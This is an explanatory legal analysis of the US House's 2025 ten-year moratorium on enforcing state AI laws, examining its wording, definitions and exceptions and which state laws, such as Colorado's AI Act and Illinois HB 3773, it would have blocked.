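# The House's 2025 moratorium on state AI laws: what its text covered and which laws it would have blocked

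## What did the moratorium say, and what did it count as AI?

The moratorium was a clause in the budget bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. For ten years it would have stopped states, counties and cities from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. It was section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The same section appropriated $500 million for AI in federal computer systems. The Senate removed the moratorium before the bill became law.

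A moratorium like this works by preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts valid federal law above state law, so Congress can override state rules in a field where it has power to legislate. It usually replaces them with a federal rule. In May 2025 there was no general federal AI statute to replace them, and the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) described preemption without a federal replacement as uncommon. Meanwhile, states were passing their own AI laws. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) listed California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah as states with AI laws at risk, and put the number of pending state bills at more than 1,000.

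Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published the text on 11 May 2025. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that he credited the language to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House AI Task Force. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records that the committee approved the communications part of the bill, which included the moratorium, by 29–24 on 14 May. Some press reports give the tally as 30–24, but that was the vote on the health part. The full House passed an amended version of the bill by 215–214 on 22 May, and the Senate struck the moratorium on 1 July. No court ever interpreted the moratorium, so any account of its reach is a prediction of how judges would have read it.

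### Two versions of one sentence

The committee text survives in the US House of Representatives' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) as the Budget Committee reported it on 20 May. The amended wording is in the US House of Representatives' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* as the full chamber passed it two days later. Split into its parts, the operative sentence changed like this:

| Part of the sentence | Committee text | House-passed text |
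|---|---|---|
| The bar | "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" | The same |
| The period | Ten years from enactment, at the end of the sentence | Ten years from enactment, directly after "enforce" |
| The laws | "any law or regulation" | "any law or regulation of that State or a political subdivision thereof" |
| What those laws do | "regulating" | "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" |
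| The technology | AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | The same three, "entered into interstate commerce" |

Both versions exempted laws listed in a second paragraph, called the rule of construction. The House-passed text added to that list any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The longer string of verbs could have narrowed the clause a little. Courts often read the general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, so a law that subsidizes AI research might have fallen outside the clause because it neither limits nor restricts anything. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) noted that a court might also confine the phrase to laws whose title or main focus is AI, though he thought the plain meaning was against it. David Brody (2025), a civil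 rights lawyer, argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the new verbs did not change the sentence's meaning, because "otherwise regulating" covers every form of regulation.

This reflects a bigger disagreement about whether a law can "regulate" AI without mentioning it. Two experts quoted in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) took opposite sides. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who defended the moratorium, thought the test was whether a law singles out AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied, in effect, that a law can regulate something without targeting it, as a speed limit does with trucks and bicycles. The wording favors Venzke. The rule of construction has an exception for generally applicable laws, meaning laws that apply to conduct or products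 at large, and Congress would have had little need for it if the main sentence reached only AI-specific laws. Drafters do add exceptions out of caution, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that an ordinary consumer protection law would have needed the exception to stay enforceable.

The words "entered into interstate commerce" tie the clause to Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. They would have excluded little, because software sold or used over the internet routinely crosses state lines. Brody also notes that the Supreme Court counts even local activity as interstate commerce when it substantially affects that commerce.

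The change may have mattered more for laws on a government's own use of AI. *Policy analysis*, an early reading by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, had found the committee text unclear about them. Haykel judged that the House-passed text would probably spare two such laws, since they did not seem to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. That reading is generous, because the interstate commerce phrase describes the system regardless of who uses it, and software that an agency buys from an out-of-state vendor has entered interstate commerce. Laws on trained but not yet released models perhaps had a stronger case for exemption, because such models have arguably not entered commerce.

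The House-passed text also made a smaller change, adding the words "of that State" to the main sentence so that it covered only a state's own laws and those of its localities. Read literally, the committee's version barred a state from enforcing "any law", including federal law, unless an exception applied. This mattered because several federal statutes let state attorneys general sue to enforce them.

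According to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson said the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcement against child sexual abuse material and for keeping criminal penalties for AI abuses intact. Those reasons fit the criminal-penalty exception well, but they don't obviously explain the new verbs or the reference to interstate commerce.

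### The four definitions

The bill used the definition of artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which describes a "machine-based system" that, for objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the Act, AI systems use machine and human inputs to perceive those environments, turn the perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. Chilson, despite supporting the moratorium, told Hendrix that this definition was arguably broad enough to include advanced spreadsheets and databases.

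Under the moratorium, an AI model was any piece of software within an information system that applies AI and turns a given set of inputs into outputs through "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". A large language model, the kind of program that generates a chatbot's replies, easily fits this definition.

The definition of an AI system changed between the two versions. The committee text defined it as "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs on AI, even if only partly. The House-passed text dropped "software" and "application", which is odd because most AI systems are software. The spokesperson's reported reasons don't address this deletion. A company arguing that the moratorium covered its system could still have relied on "tool", "utility" and "data system". A state defending its law would have answered that Congress removed the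 two most natural words for an app and must have had a reason.

An automated decision system had the same definition in both versions, and it is the broadest of the four. It has three elements:

- a "computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence";
- "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation";
- a role for that output, which is "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

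AI is only one of four possible origins for the process, so a system could qualify without using AI. The third element is also broad. Zweifel-Keegan observed that the bill covered systems that only influence a decision, as well as those that "replace human decision making", the standard in California's draft regulations. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Hendrix that the definition would extend to decisions as minor as scheduling a meeting. It also covered tools that some states require companies to use. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) pointed out that software that checks whether a user is underage, or flags harmful content for children, issues a classification in place of a human judgment. Republican legislatures had passed many of the laws requiring such checks.

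Brody summarized the definition as "any meaningful use of a computer". That is too broad, because he treats every output short of raw binary code as "simplified". His reading makes the word redundant, and courts try to give each word in a statute some effect. A typed letter or a video call is not much like a score, a classification or a recommendation, but much ordinary business software does produce those outputs.

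### Three tools under the definitions

A general-purpose chatbot might have counted as an automated decision system in some uses but not others. Machine learning produces its answers, but a long conversational reply is not obviously a "simplified output", and a user chatting for company may not be deciding anything. If a user asks which of two medicines to take, however, the chatbot's recommendation could well influence a decision. This difference would rarely have mattered, because the underlying language model met the definition of an AI model anyway.

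Coverage is less clear for an app that one company builds on another company's model. Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* (2025) warned that if "system" did not include such apps, the moratorium would not block many of the bills then before state legislatures. The committee text included the word "application", which would have covered these apps. The House-passed text did not include that word, but I expect most judges would still call a chatbot app a tool that operates using AI.

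A credit score built by statistical modeling is the clearest of the three. Suppose a lender fits a regression to past borrowers' repayment records and uses it to score each applicant. The definition lists both statistical modeling and scores, and the lender relies on the score to decide who gets a loan. Such a score need not involve AI in the everyday sense, and lenders have used them for decades. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Hendrix that credit scoring was among the "AI adjacent" subjects whose state laws the moratorium put at risk.

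The spreadsheet is harder to classify. An employer enters each job applicant's test result and years of experience, multiplies them by weights, and sorts the totals. The ranking is a simplified output, and it influences who gets an interview, so whether the spreadsheet qualifies depends on where the weights came from. If the employer derived them by analyzing how earlier hires performed, the spreadsheet comes from statistical modeling and qualifies. If a manager picked them, the answer depends on the meaning of "data analytics", which the bill left undefined. Brody would include nearly all computing under that term. A state could answer that the process must be "derived from" analytics, and that a formula based on a manager's guesses is not.

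The moratorium would have blocked a state law only if the law regulated a tool that met one of the definitions and no exception applied. On Chilson's view, the loose definitions did little harm, because the clause would not cover a lending law that never singles out automated scoring. On Venzke's view, they mattered a great deal, because a general law regulates every spreadsheet a state applies it to.

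### A bar on enforcement

Both versions use the verb "enforce", and neither banned states from enacting AI laws, though some accounts, including IAPP's, described such a ban. Legislatures could have kept passing AI laws during the ten years, and older statutes would have remained in place, but a state could not have used any of these laws to fine a company or take it to court.

The clause also covered existing laws, since it applied to "any law or regulation" and had no cutoff date. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium in 2024. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a post in which he described a moratorium on "NEW state regulatory enactments" that would leave existing law in place. Scherer wondered whether the bill's coverage of existing laws was a drafting error. That is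 hard to argue, because the House rewrote the sentence before passing it and kept the words "any law or regulation".

The clause named only states and their subdivisions, so it was unclear whether it would have covered private lawsuits. Brody argued that it would have, because a state court enforces state law by applying it, even in a suit between private parties. He relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a private defamation suit in state court. The bill's rule of construction somewhat supports his argument, because it mentions "civil liability" among the requirements that could make a law lose its protection. The drafters evidently had more than regulators' fines in mind.

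DLA Piper said it was unclear what would happen when the ten years ended, particularly whether states could then pursue breaches from within that period. The committee text put the ten-year phrase last, where it could attach to "regulating" as easily as to "enforce", so a company could have claimed permanent immunity for whatever it did in that decade. The House moved the phrase next to "enforce", and the more natural reading became that states could pursue those breaches once the ten years were over. A company that broke a state AI law in the ninth year might then have faced a suit in the eleventh, if the state's time limit for suing had not run out.

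## Which laws did the exceptions protect?

A state could still have enforced a law regulating AI if that law fit the rule of construction, the moratorium's second paragraph. The bill that went to the floor of the US House of Representatives on 20 May set four conditions there. The version that the US House of Representatives passed two days later merged the first two and added an exception for crimes:

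| Subject | Committee text | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| Easing deployment | The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal impediments to AI or to facilitate its deployment or operation | The same |
| Streamlining | The law's "primary purpose and effect" is to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning or procurement so as to help AI adoption | The same, as an alternative to easing deployment |
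| Requirements | The law puts no "substantive" requirement on AI, unless federal law imposes it or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on comparable non-AI systems | The same |
| Fees and bonds | The law charges none, unless they are reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable systems | The same |
| Crimes | No exception | Any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty |
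| Connecting words | "and" before the last condition | "or" between easing and streamlining, "and" before the fee condition, "or" before the exception for crimes |

### The conditions

The purpose condition was for laws that help AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), two supporters of the moratorium, give the example of a law that makes it easier to test AI in some sector in their question-and-answer piece, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Such laws needed an exception because they still count as regulation. Frazier and Thierer quote the legal scholar Barak Orbach, who notes that regulation often enables or adjusts an activity without restricting it. A statute that lets driverless cars onto public roads regulates them in that sense. A law also needed the right effect, so one that legislators meant to help AI could have failed to qualify if it mostly slowed companies down.

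The requirements condition depended on the word "substantive", which the bill didn't define. Lawyers' usual contrast between substantive and procedural rules doesn't work well here, because the bill's list of substantive requirements includes "documentation" along with design, performance, data handling, civil liability and taxes, and ends with "or other requirement". A duty to keep records about an AI system would probably have counted as substantive.

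That list also includes fees, so a state fee on AI had to come from federal law or a generally applicable law. A separate condition required the fee to be reasonable and cost-based. A state registration fee charged only to AI developers to raise revenue would have met neither requirement.

The exception for crimes was the simplest. Because "or" separates it from the other conditions, a provision needed only a criminal penalty to survive. States could still have prosecuted people who used AI for fraud, stalking or hacking. The moratorium would have limited civil enforcement more, and Brody points out that states pursue much fraud through civil suits because criminal convictions are harder to win. A company could also have used the words "to the extent that" to argue that if a provision carried both civil and criminal penalties, only the criminal part survived.

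This exception set no minimum penalty, so a legislature could have kept an AI law enforceable by making each violation a minor criminal offense. The moratorium might therefore have pushed states toward criminal law, although its supporters defended it as a way to lighten regulation.

### "And" or "or"

Many people described the conditions as alternatives, any one of which was enough to exempt a law. Frazier and Thierer list them as separate ways for a law to stay enforceable, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) summarizes them as distinct categories: pro-innovation measures, federal and generally applicable laws, and criminal provisions. If this reading was right, a general consumer protection law would have stayed enforceable because it was general.

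Under the text of both versions, a law had to meet several conditions at once to be protected. The committee text protected "any law or regulation that" met the first, second, third "and" fourth conditions. Read literally, this required a law to have two primary purposes, easing AI deployment and streamlining procedures, and also to pass the tests on requirements and fees. The House-passed text removed that oddity by putting "or" between the two purposes, but it kept "and" for the rest. Someone had evidently looked at the connecting words, which makes it harder to dismiss the remaining "and" as a slip.

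The bill's phrasing resembles a sign offering free entry to "any visitor who is under 12, lives in the city and has a library card", under which a child without a card would have to pay. An "and" can also join separate groups, as in a sign offering free entry to "children, students and pensioners".

Brody based his argument on this word. A general law, such as contract law, does not exist to promote AI, so it fails the purpose condition, and being general does not protect it. He also called it practically impossible for any law to satisfy the purpose and requirements conditions together, since the first favors technology and the second demands equal treatment. That overstates the conflict, because a law that only repeals a permit requirement for AI has the right purpose, imposes no requirements and charges no fees, so it meets every condition. The paragraph therefore still has an effect when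 read literally, since it protects deregulatory laws that don't add new burdens on AI. Under that reading, the reference to generally applicable law would let a statute on driverless cars, for instance, carry over the insurance rules that apply to every car.

Changing "and" to "or" throughout would have caused the opposite problem, as Brody also notes. A law could then have qualified for an exception just by charging no AI-specific fee. A state could have required every AI developer to pass a safety test despite the moratorium, as long as the test was free.

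A third reading fits the drafters' likely aim better. Under it, a law had to meet the fee condition and either the purpose condition or the requirements condition. Every part of the paragraph then has an effect, and general laws are protected. But a judge would have had to add an "or" that the House did not write.

### The dispute over generally applicable law

Zweifel-Keegan, writing about the committee text before the markup, thought the ban seemed designed to avoid any technology-neutral law. It would potentially have exempted civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws that treat a harm the same way whether or not AI caused it. He reached this conclusion by treating the requirements condition as if it were a separate exemption. He also listed laws that impose no fee or bond as exempt. If that were a separate exemption too, it would have protected most of the AI-specific laws he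 expected the moratorium to block.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, rejected the supporters' claim. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), an article mainly about Senate budget rules, he wrote that neither the committee text nor the House-passed text appeared to support an exemption for generally applicable law. He did not analyze the conditions, but the "and" in both versions supports his reading.

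Brody's second objection would have applied even if the House had fixed the connecting words. The requirements condition protected a general law only if it treated AI the same way as systems with "comparable functions" that were not themselves automated decision systems. A ban on racial discrimination by shops would meet this condition because it covers shop counters as well as websites. Brody doubted that a law against landlords using software to raise rents unfairly would meet it. He expected that courts would need at least five to ten years to settle such cases, and that in the meantime anyone could seek immunity from civil law by adding some technology to what they did.

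This objection depends partly on his view that any meaningful use of a computer counts as an automated decision system. On a narrower reading, a court could compare an AI tool with a paper form or simple software that follows rules a person wrote. But the problem remains for tasks that nobody could do without data analysis. For example, a state law on searching millions of photographs for one face has no obvious non-AI comparison.

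Frazier and Thierer answered that governments could still have used their "many existing laws and regulations" against harms from AI. They named laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product defects, as well as common-law remedies, which are rights to sue that judges have developed without a statute. They called the requirements condition a "crucial exception". As a mixed case, they imagined a state that has a general privacy law and then requires impact assessments only from companies using AI models. They wrote that the moratorium could have blocked the assessment requirement while leaving the general privacy rules in force.

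The bill did not clearly provide for that split. Its exception for crimes applies to "any provision" of a law, but its other exceptions apply to "any law or regulation". A privacy statute with one AI-specific section imposes a requirement on AI, so a company could have argued that the whole statute lost its protection. Judges would probably have resisted this argument, since a single section of a statute is also a law in the ordinary sense.

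A bigger problem with Frazier and Thierer's drafting advice is that the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name. They suggested that a state worried about AI bias in lending should avoid naming AI and instead strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". Such a law would have singled out one of the three technologies that states could not regulate, and its requirements would not have applied to anything outside that group.

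Weil and Brody have the better argument that the wording did not exempt a law merely because it was generally applicable. That doesn't prove Brody's conclusion that the moratorium would have blocked nearly all civil law involving computers, because a general law that didn't "regulate" AI would have needed no exception. His reading of "and" also weakens his case for that conclusion. If the exception for general laws covered only those that promote AI, its inclusion is weaker evidence that ordinary statutes needed one.

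States could also have invoked the presumption against preemption, under which courts do not read a federal statute as displacing traditional state powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. Frazier and Thierer expected the presumption to favor a narrow reading where the moratorium was ambiguous, though they acknowledged a debate over whether it applies when Congress expressly preempts state law. Many judges would probably have kept general laws in force, but a state attorney general would first have had to win that argument against companies with good textual grounds for opposing it.

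### A hiring algorithm under two laws

*Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* (Solomon and Frerick, 2025) describes Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through a hiring platform made by the software company Workday. Rejections often came within hours. He suspects that Workday's algorithms discriminated against him because of his age, race and mental health. An applicant in a similar position might sue an employer under a state law that bans job discrimination by any means and never mentions AI.

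Now suppose the employer is in Illinois and the state relies instead on HB 3773, a 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. The law bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. It also requires them to notify workers when they use AI for such decisions.

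| Step | General ban on job discrimination | Illinois HB 3773 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the moratorium cover the tool? | Yes, because it scores applicants | Yes, for the same reason |
| Does the law regulate the tool? | Disputed, because it doesn't single out AI | Yes |
| Is the law's main purpose to ease AI use? | No | No |
| Does it pass the requirements condition? | Probably, because an employer using a paper test faces the same liability | No, at least for the duty to notify |
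| Does it pass the fee condition? | Yes, it charges none | Yes, it charges none |
| Does the exception for crimes apply? | Usually not, because the remedies are civil | No |
| Result if a law must meet every condition | Blocked, if the law regulates the tool | Blocked |
| Result if any one condition is enough | Enforceable | Enforceable |
| Result if a law needs the right purpose or requirements, and must also pass on fees | Enforceable | Blocked |

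The last row shows the result that the moratorium's supporters described. The row above it shows why the conditions could not all have been alternatives. If meeting any one of them had been enough, HB 3773 would have survived because it charges no fee, even though it is the kind of AI-specific law that supporters wanted to stop.

Illinois could have made two arguments for HB 3773. The first was that the law meets the requirements condition because it places requirements on employers, not on AI systems. This argument is weak because every law ultimately binds people or companies, so accepting it would have left the condition with almost nothing to exclude. The better argument was that HB 3773 is part of a generally applicable law, the Human Rights Act, and that its ban on discriminatory effects only applies the Act's general principle to one tool. That might have saved the ban, to the extent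 that the Act already prohibited the same effects from a paper test. It could not have saved the duty to notify, because an employer using a paper test has no such duty.

The employer's strongest reply would have been that the exceptions protected only whole laws. On that reading, the entire Illinois Human Rights Act might have lost its protection wherever an employer used an algorithm, because Illinois added a paragraph on AI to it in 2024. A court would have been reluctant to reach that result, but the employer could have pointed out that the word "provision" appears only in the exception for crimes.

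Even on the supporters' reading, the employer in Illinois would not have had to tell the applicant that it used AI, though the applicant could still have relied on the general ban. Solomon and Frerick explain that people challenging an algorithm must show that it caused the harm, that vendors often treat their systems as trade secrets, and that courts often want proof before claimants have seen the relevant documents. An applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved would find the general ban harder to use.

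### Attempts to mend the exceptions

In late June 2025, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on an amendment to the Senate's version of the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that the deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five, and that Blackburn dropped her plan to strike it from the bill. She said the new wording would exempt state laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

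The amendment named examples of the generally applicable laws it protected. According to Engadget's *Moratorium on state AI laws set to pass, with some exemptions*, they included laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. These laws were protected only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

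The amendment also rearranged the paragraph. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, thought the change was probably meant to clarify that the fee condition applied both to laws promoting AI and to generally applicable laws. The House's supporters had always described the exceptions this way, as two separate ways for a law to be exempt, with one shared limit on fees. This suggests that the "and" in the House bill was a drafting mistake, though a later Senate draft is weak evidence of what the House meant.

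Arnold and Bullock argued that the burden test would probably have defeated the amendment's purpose. They read the test as applying to every law on the list, because a comma separates it from the examples. Their main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from imitation and which Blackburn wanted to save. Nearly all of that law's burden falls on AI companies, so the burden is easy to call disproportionate. They added that some laws on facial recognition or data protection, which might have counted as generally applicable before, could have lost their exemption.

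R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* gave the supporters' view that the amendment simply named a few laws the exemption already covered. Opponents thought the amendment made things worse. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quoted a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which said states would have to prove that their laws passed the burden test. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar point in its *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, which warned of a direct impact on thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies.

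The claim about proof is doubtful, because a company that raises preemption as a defense ordinarily has to establish it. Arnold and Bullock's point about the comma is more serious. The test refers to what a law needs to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes, so a state could have argued that a heavy burden on AI isn't undue when AI causes most of the harm. But the test lists "disproportionate" separately, and a law written in response to voice cloning will always burden companies that clone voices the most.

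In the case of the hiring algorithm, the amendment would have better protected the general ban on job discrimination. The examples Engadget quoted did not include job discrimination laws, but they were only illustrations, and R Street counted civil rights law as generally applicable. HB 3773 would still have been vulnerable because it names AI. The amendment never took effect. Andrews, then a staff writer at the IAPP, reported that Blackburn backed out of the deal and joined the Democrats' effort to remove the moratorium.

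The named examples left the meaning of "generally applicable" unsettled. Bullock wrote in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (December 2025) that experts agree on little beyond the core idea of a law that doesn't single out AI. They disagree about whether the term covers laws that never mention AI but respond to problems it created, and older laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. His institute had found no court decisions that helped much with either question.

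A 2026 proposal instead narrowed the ban itself. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, whom Guthrie had credited with the 2025 language, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, released for comment before a bill was introduced. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would preempt state laws "related to AI development" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

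The exceptions would matter much less if the ban covered only AI development. HB 3773 governs how employers use AI, so it would probably fall outside such a ban and need no exception. The line between development and use could still be hard to draw for an employer that trains a model on its own hiring records, because that employer is doing both.

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would spare companies from facing different rules in each state by setting federal standards for how they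 assess catastrophic risks, report incidents, disclose information and undergo outside audits. Those standards would apply to developers of the most advanced models and have little overlap with a state law on hiring algorithms.

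## Which state laws would it have blocked?

The moratorium would most clearly have blocked state laws that named AI, put duties on the companies building or using it, and carried only civil penalties. Such laws "regulate" AI under both Chilson's narrow reading and Venzke's broad one, and no exception applies to them. Readers of the House-passed text disagreed about the many other laws that met only part of that description.

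Cantwell and Haykel each inventoried the laws while the Senate was considering the bill. Cantwell sorted them into six groups in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* and described most of them as blocked. Haykel rated 16 enacted laws in his paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). He thought the moratorium would likely void six, might void eight, and was unlikely to void two.

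Both inventories came from opponents of the moratorium, who had a reason to make it look sweeping. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that ARI opposed the moratorium and had received money from funders including Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network. Haykel's ratings are the more careful of the two. He accepted that federal preemption could spare small companies the cost of following many different state laws, and he attached a counterargument to seven of his eight "possible" ratings.

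Forty state attorneys general of both parties warned Congress in a letter that the committee text endangered "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", some of them long-standing (Gorecki, Chun and Singer of the law firm Kelley Drye, *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, 2025). That figure is hard to check because it combines enacted laws with pending bills and depends on what counts as an AI law. For California in 2024 alone, The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* counted more than 20 threatened laws, while Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) counted 18 that the governor had signed.

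| Law | Cantwell | Haykel | Probable result under the House-passed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act; California's AB 2013 and SB 942 | Blocked | Likely | Blocked |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | Blocked | Likely | Disclosure duties blocked |
| City bans on rent-setting algorithms | Blocked | Not rated | Blocked |
| Profiling opt-outs in privacy laws | Blocked | Possible (Texas) | Opt-outs blocked, other privacy rights kept |
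| New York's limits on addictive feeds | Not listed | Possible | Feed limits blocked |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Possibly blocked | Possible | Uncertain |
| Civil election-deepfake laws | Blocked | Possible (Wisconsin) | Uncertain, leaning toward enforceable |
| Private suits over sexual deepfakes | Mostly blocked | Not rated | Uncertain |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Not listed | Not rated | Enforceable |
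| New Hampshire's rules for state agencies | Blocked for commercial AI | Unlikely | Uncertain |

### Laws that named AI

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the broadest of these laws. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent such systems from discriminating, and deployers had to assess their impact. These are duties on "artificial intelligence systems", and the rule of construction lists both civil liability and documentation among the requirements that disqualify a law from protection.

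Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state first postponed it to June 2026, and then Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the new law applies from 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Draft rules from October kept that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

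The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated tools for important decisions, explain unfavorable results, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The moratorium would have blocked this version too, because the law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, the same phrase the moratorium used to define an automated decision system. Colorado also excluded calculators, databases and spreadsheets without machine learning, but it is doubtful that the moratorium covered those anyway.

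One part of SB 26-189 might have survived because developers would have had little reason to challenge it. This part divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault when someone sues under Colorado's general discrimination law over an automated decision, which usually protects a developer when a customer misuses its product. Polis had supported the moratorium, as EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* points out, although his state had the law most obviously at risk.

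California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, to publish a summary of the data they trained it on. The moratorium's words "otherwise regulating" would probably have covered this requirement, even if California had argued that publishing a summary neither limits nor restricts a model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI challenged it as well. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a court refused in March to halt enforcement while the case continued. The case had reached the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit by July, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, filed a brief in favor of transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

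SB 942, also from California, applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free tool for detecting content that their systems made, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a hidden one. Providers have to build the labeling into their products, so the law imposes a design requirement on the AI system itself. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, told The Markup that delaying it even a year or two would have "really negative consequences". California later postponed it by seven months, to 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

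Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, SB 149, requires certain businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. In 2025, Utah narrowed this duty to cases where a customer clearly asks and to high-risk interactions, such as those combining sensitive data with important advice. It also extended the act's expiry to 2027. The moratorium would have blocked these disclosure duties for the same reason it would have blocked California's.

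The Utah act also makes a company liable when its AI does something that would break ordinary consumer protection law. Haykel treated this as a second reason the moratorium would block the act. Losing this provision might have made little difference to Utah, because the state could still have relied on its general law against deception if a court read the moratorium's exceptions as supporters did.

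Some other employment laws belong in this group with HB 3773. Illinois's Video Interview Act of 2019 requires employers to get applicants' consent before AI evaluates their interviews, and Haykel rated it likely to be blocked. New York City's 2021 law requires audits of AI tools that screen job applicants. Neither inventory covers it, but the moratorium would have blocked it too because it regulates the tools directly.

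### Laws on what AI produces

The moratorium's main sentence names AI technologies but not the images, recordings and text they produce. Wisconsin's AB 664 requires a disclosure in paid political ads that use synthetic audio or video, and makes sponsors who leave it out civilly liable. Haykel rated the law "possible" because he thought a court might decide that it regulated AI's outputs rather than AI, and so was not blocked.

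Other states regulate election deepfakes (realistic fakes of candidates) in similar ways. Washington lets a candidate sue the sponsor of an undisclosed fake for damages or a court order. Montana gives candidates and parties a similar right during the 60 days before an election and lets its elections regulator impose civil penalties. Cantwell listed both laws, along with Arizona's civil penalty, as unenforceable under the moratorium, but did not discuss the distinction between AI and its outputs.

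The wording gives some support to that distinction. In the House-passed text published by the U.S. Congress, the definition of an AI model describes "outputs" as something a model produces, so the drafters had a word for such material and left it out of the ban. Wisconsin's duty also falls on whoever pays for the ad. A campaign can comply by adding a sentence to its video, and the company that made the video generator doesn't have to change anything.

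The exception for crimes, however, suggests that the ban did cover laws about AI outputs, such as those against fake images. IAPP's account of the House changes links the exception to child sexual abuse material and other AI abuses. If the ban had never covered laws about outputs, the House would have had little need to exempt the criminal ones. A company could also argue that forbidding people to publish what a tool makes restricts the tool.

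The states probably had the better argument for laws that bind only the speaker, since the ban names technologies and the exception may have been added only as a precaution. If that argument failed, Montana would have had trouble showing that its law was generally applicable, because the law requires a label stating that AI significantly edited the media. Some of these laws were vulnerable even without the moratorium. Brookings counted at least 16 states that passed laws on AI in elections in 2024, and a federal judge blocked California's that year in a free speech dispute.

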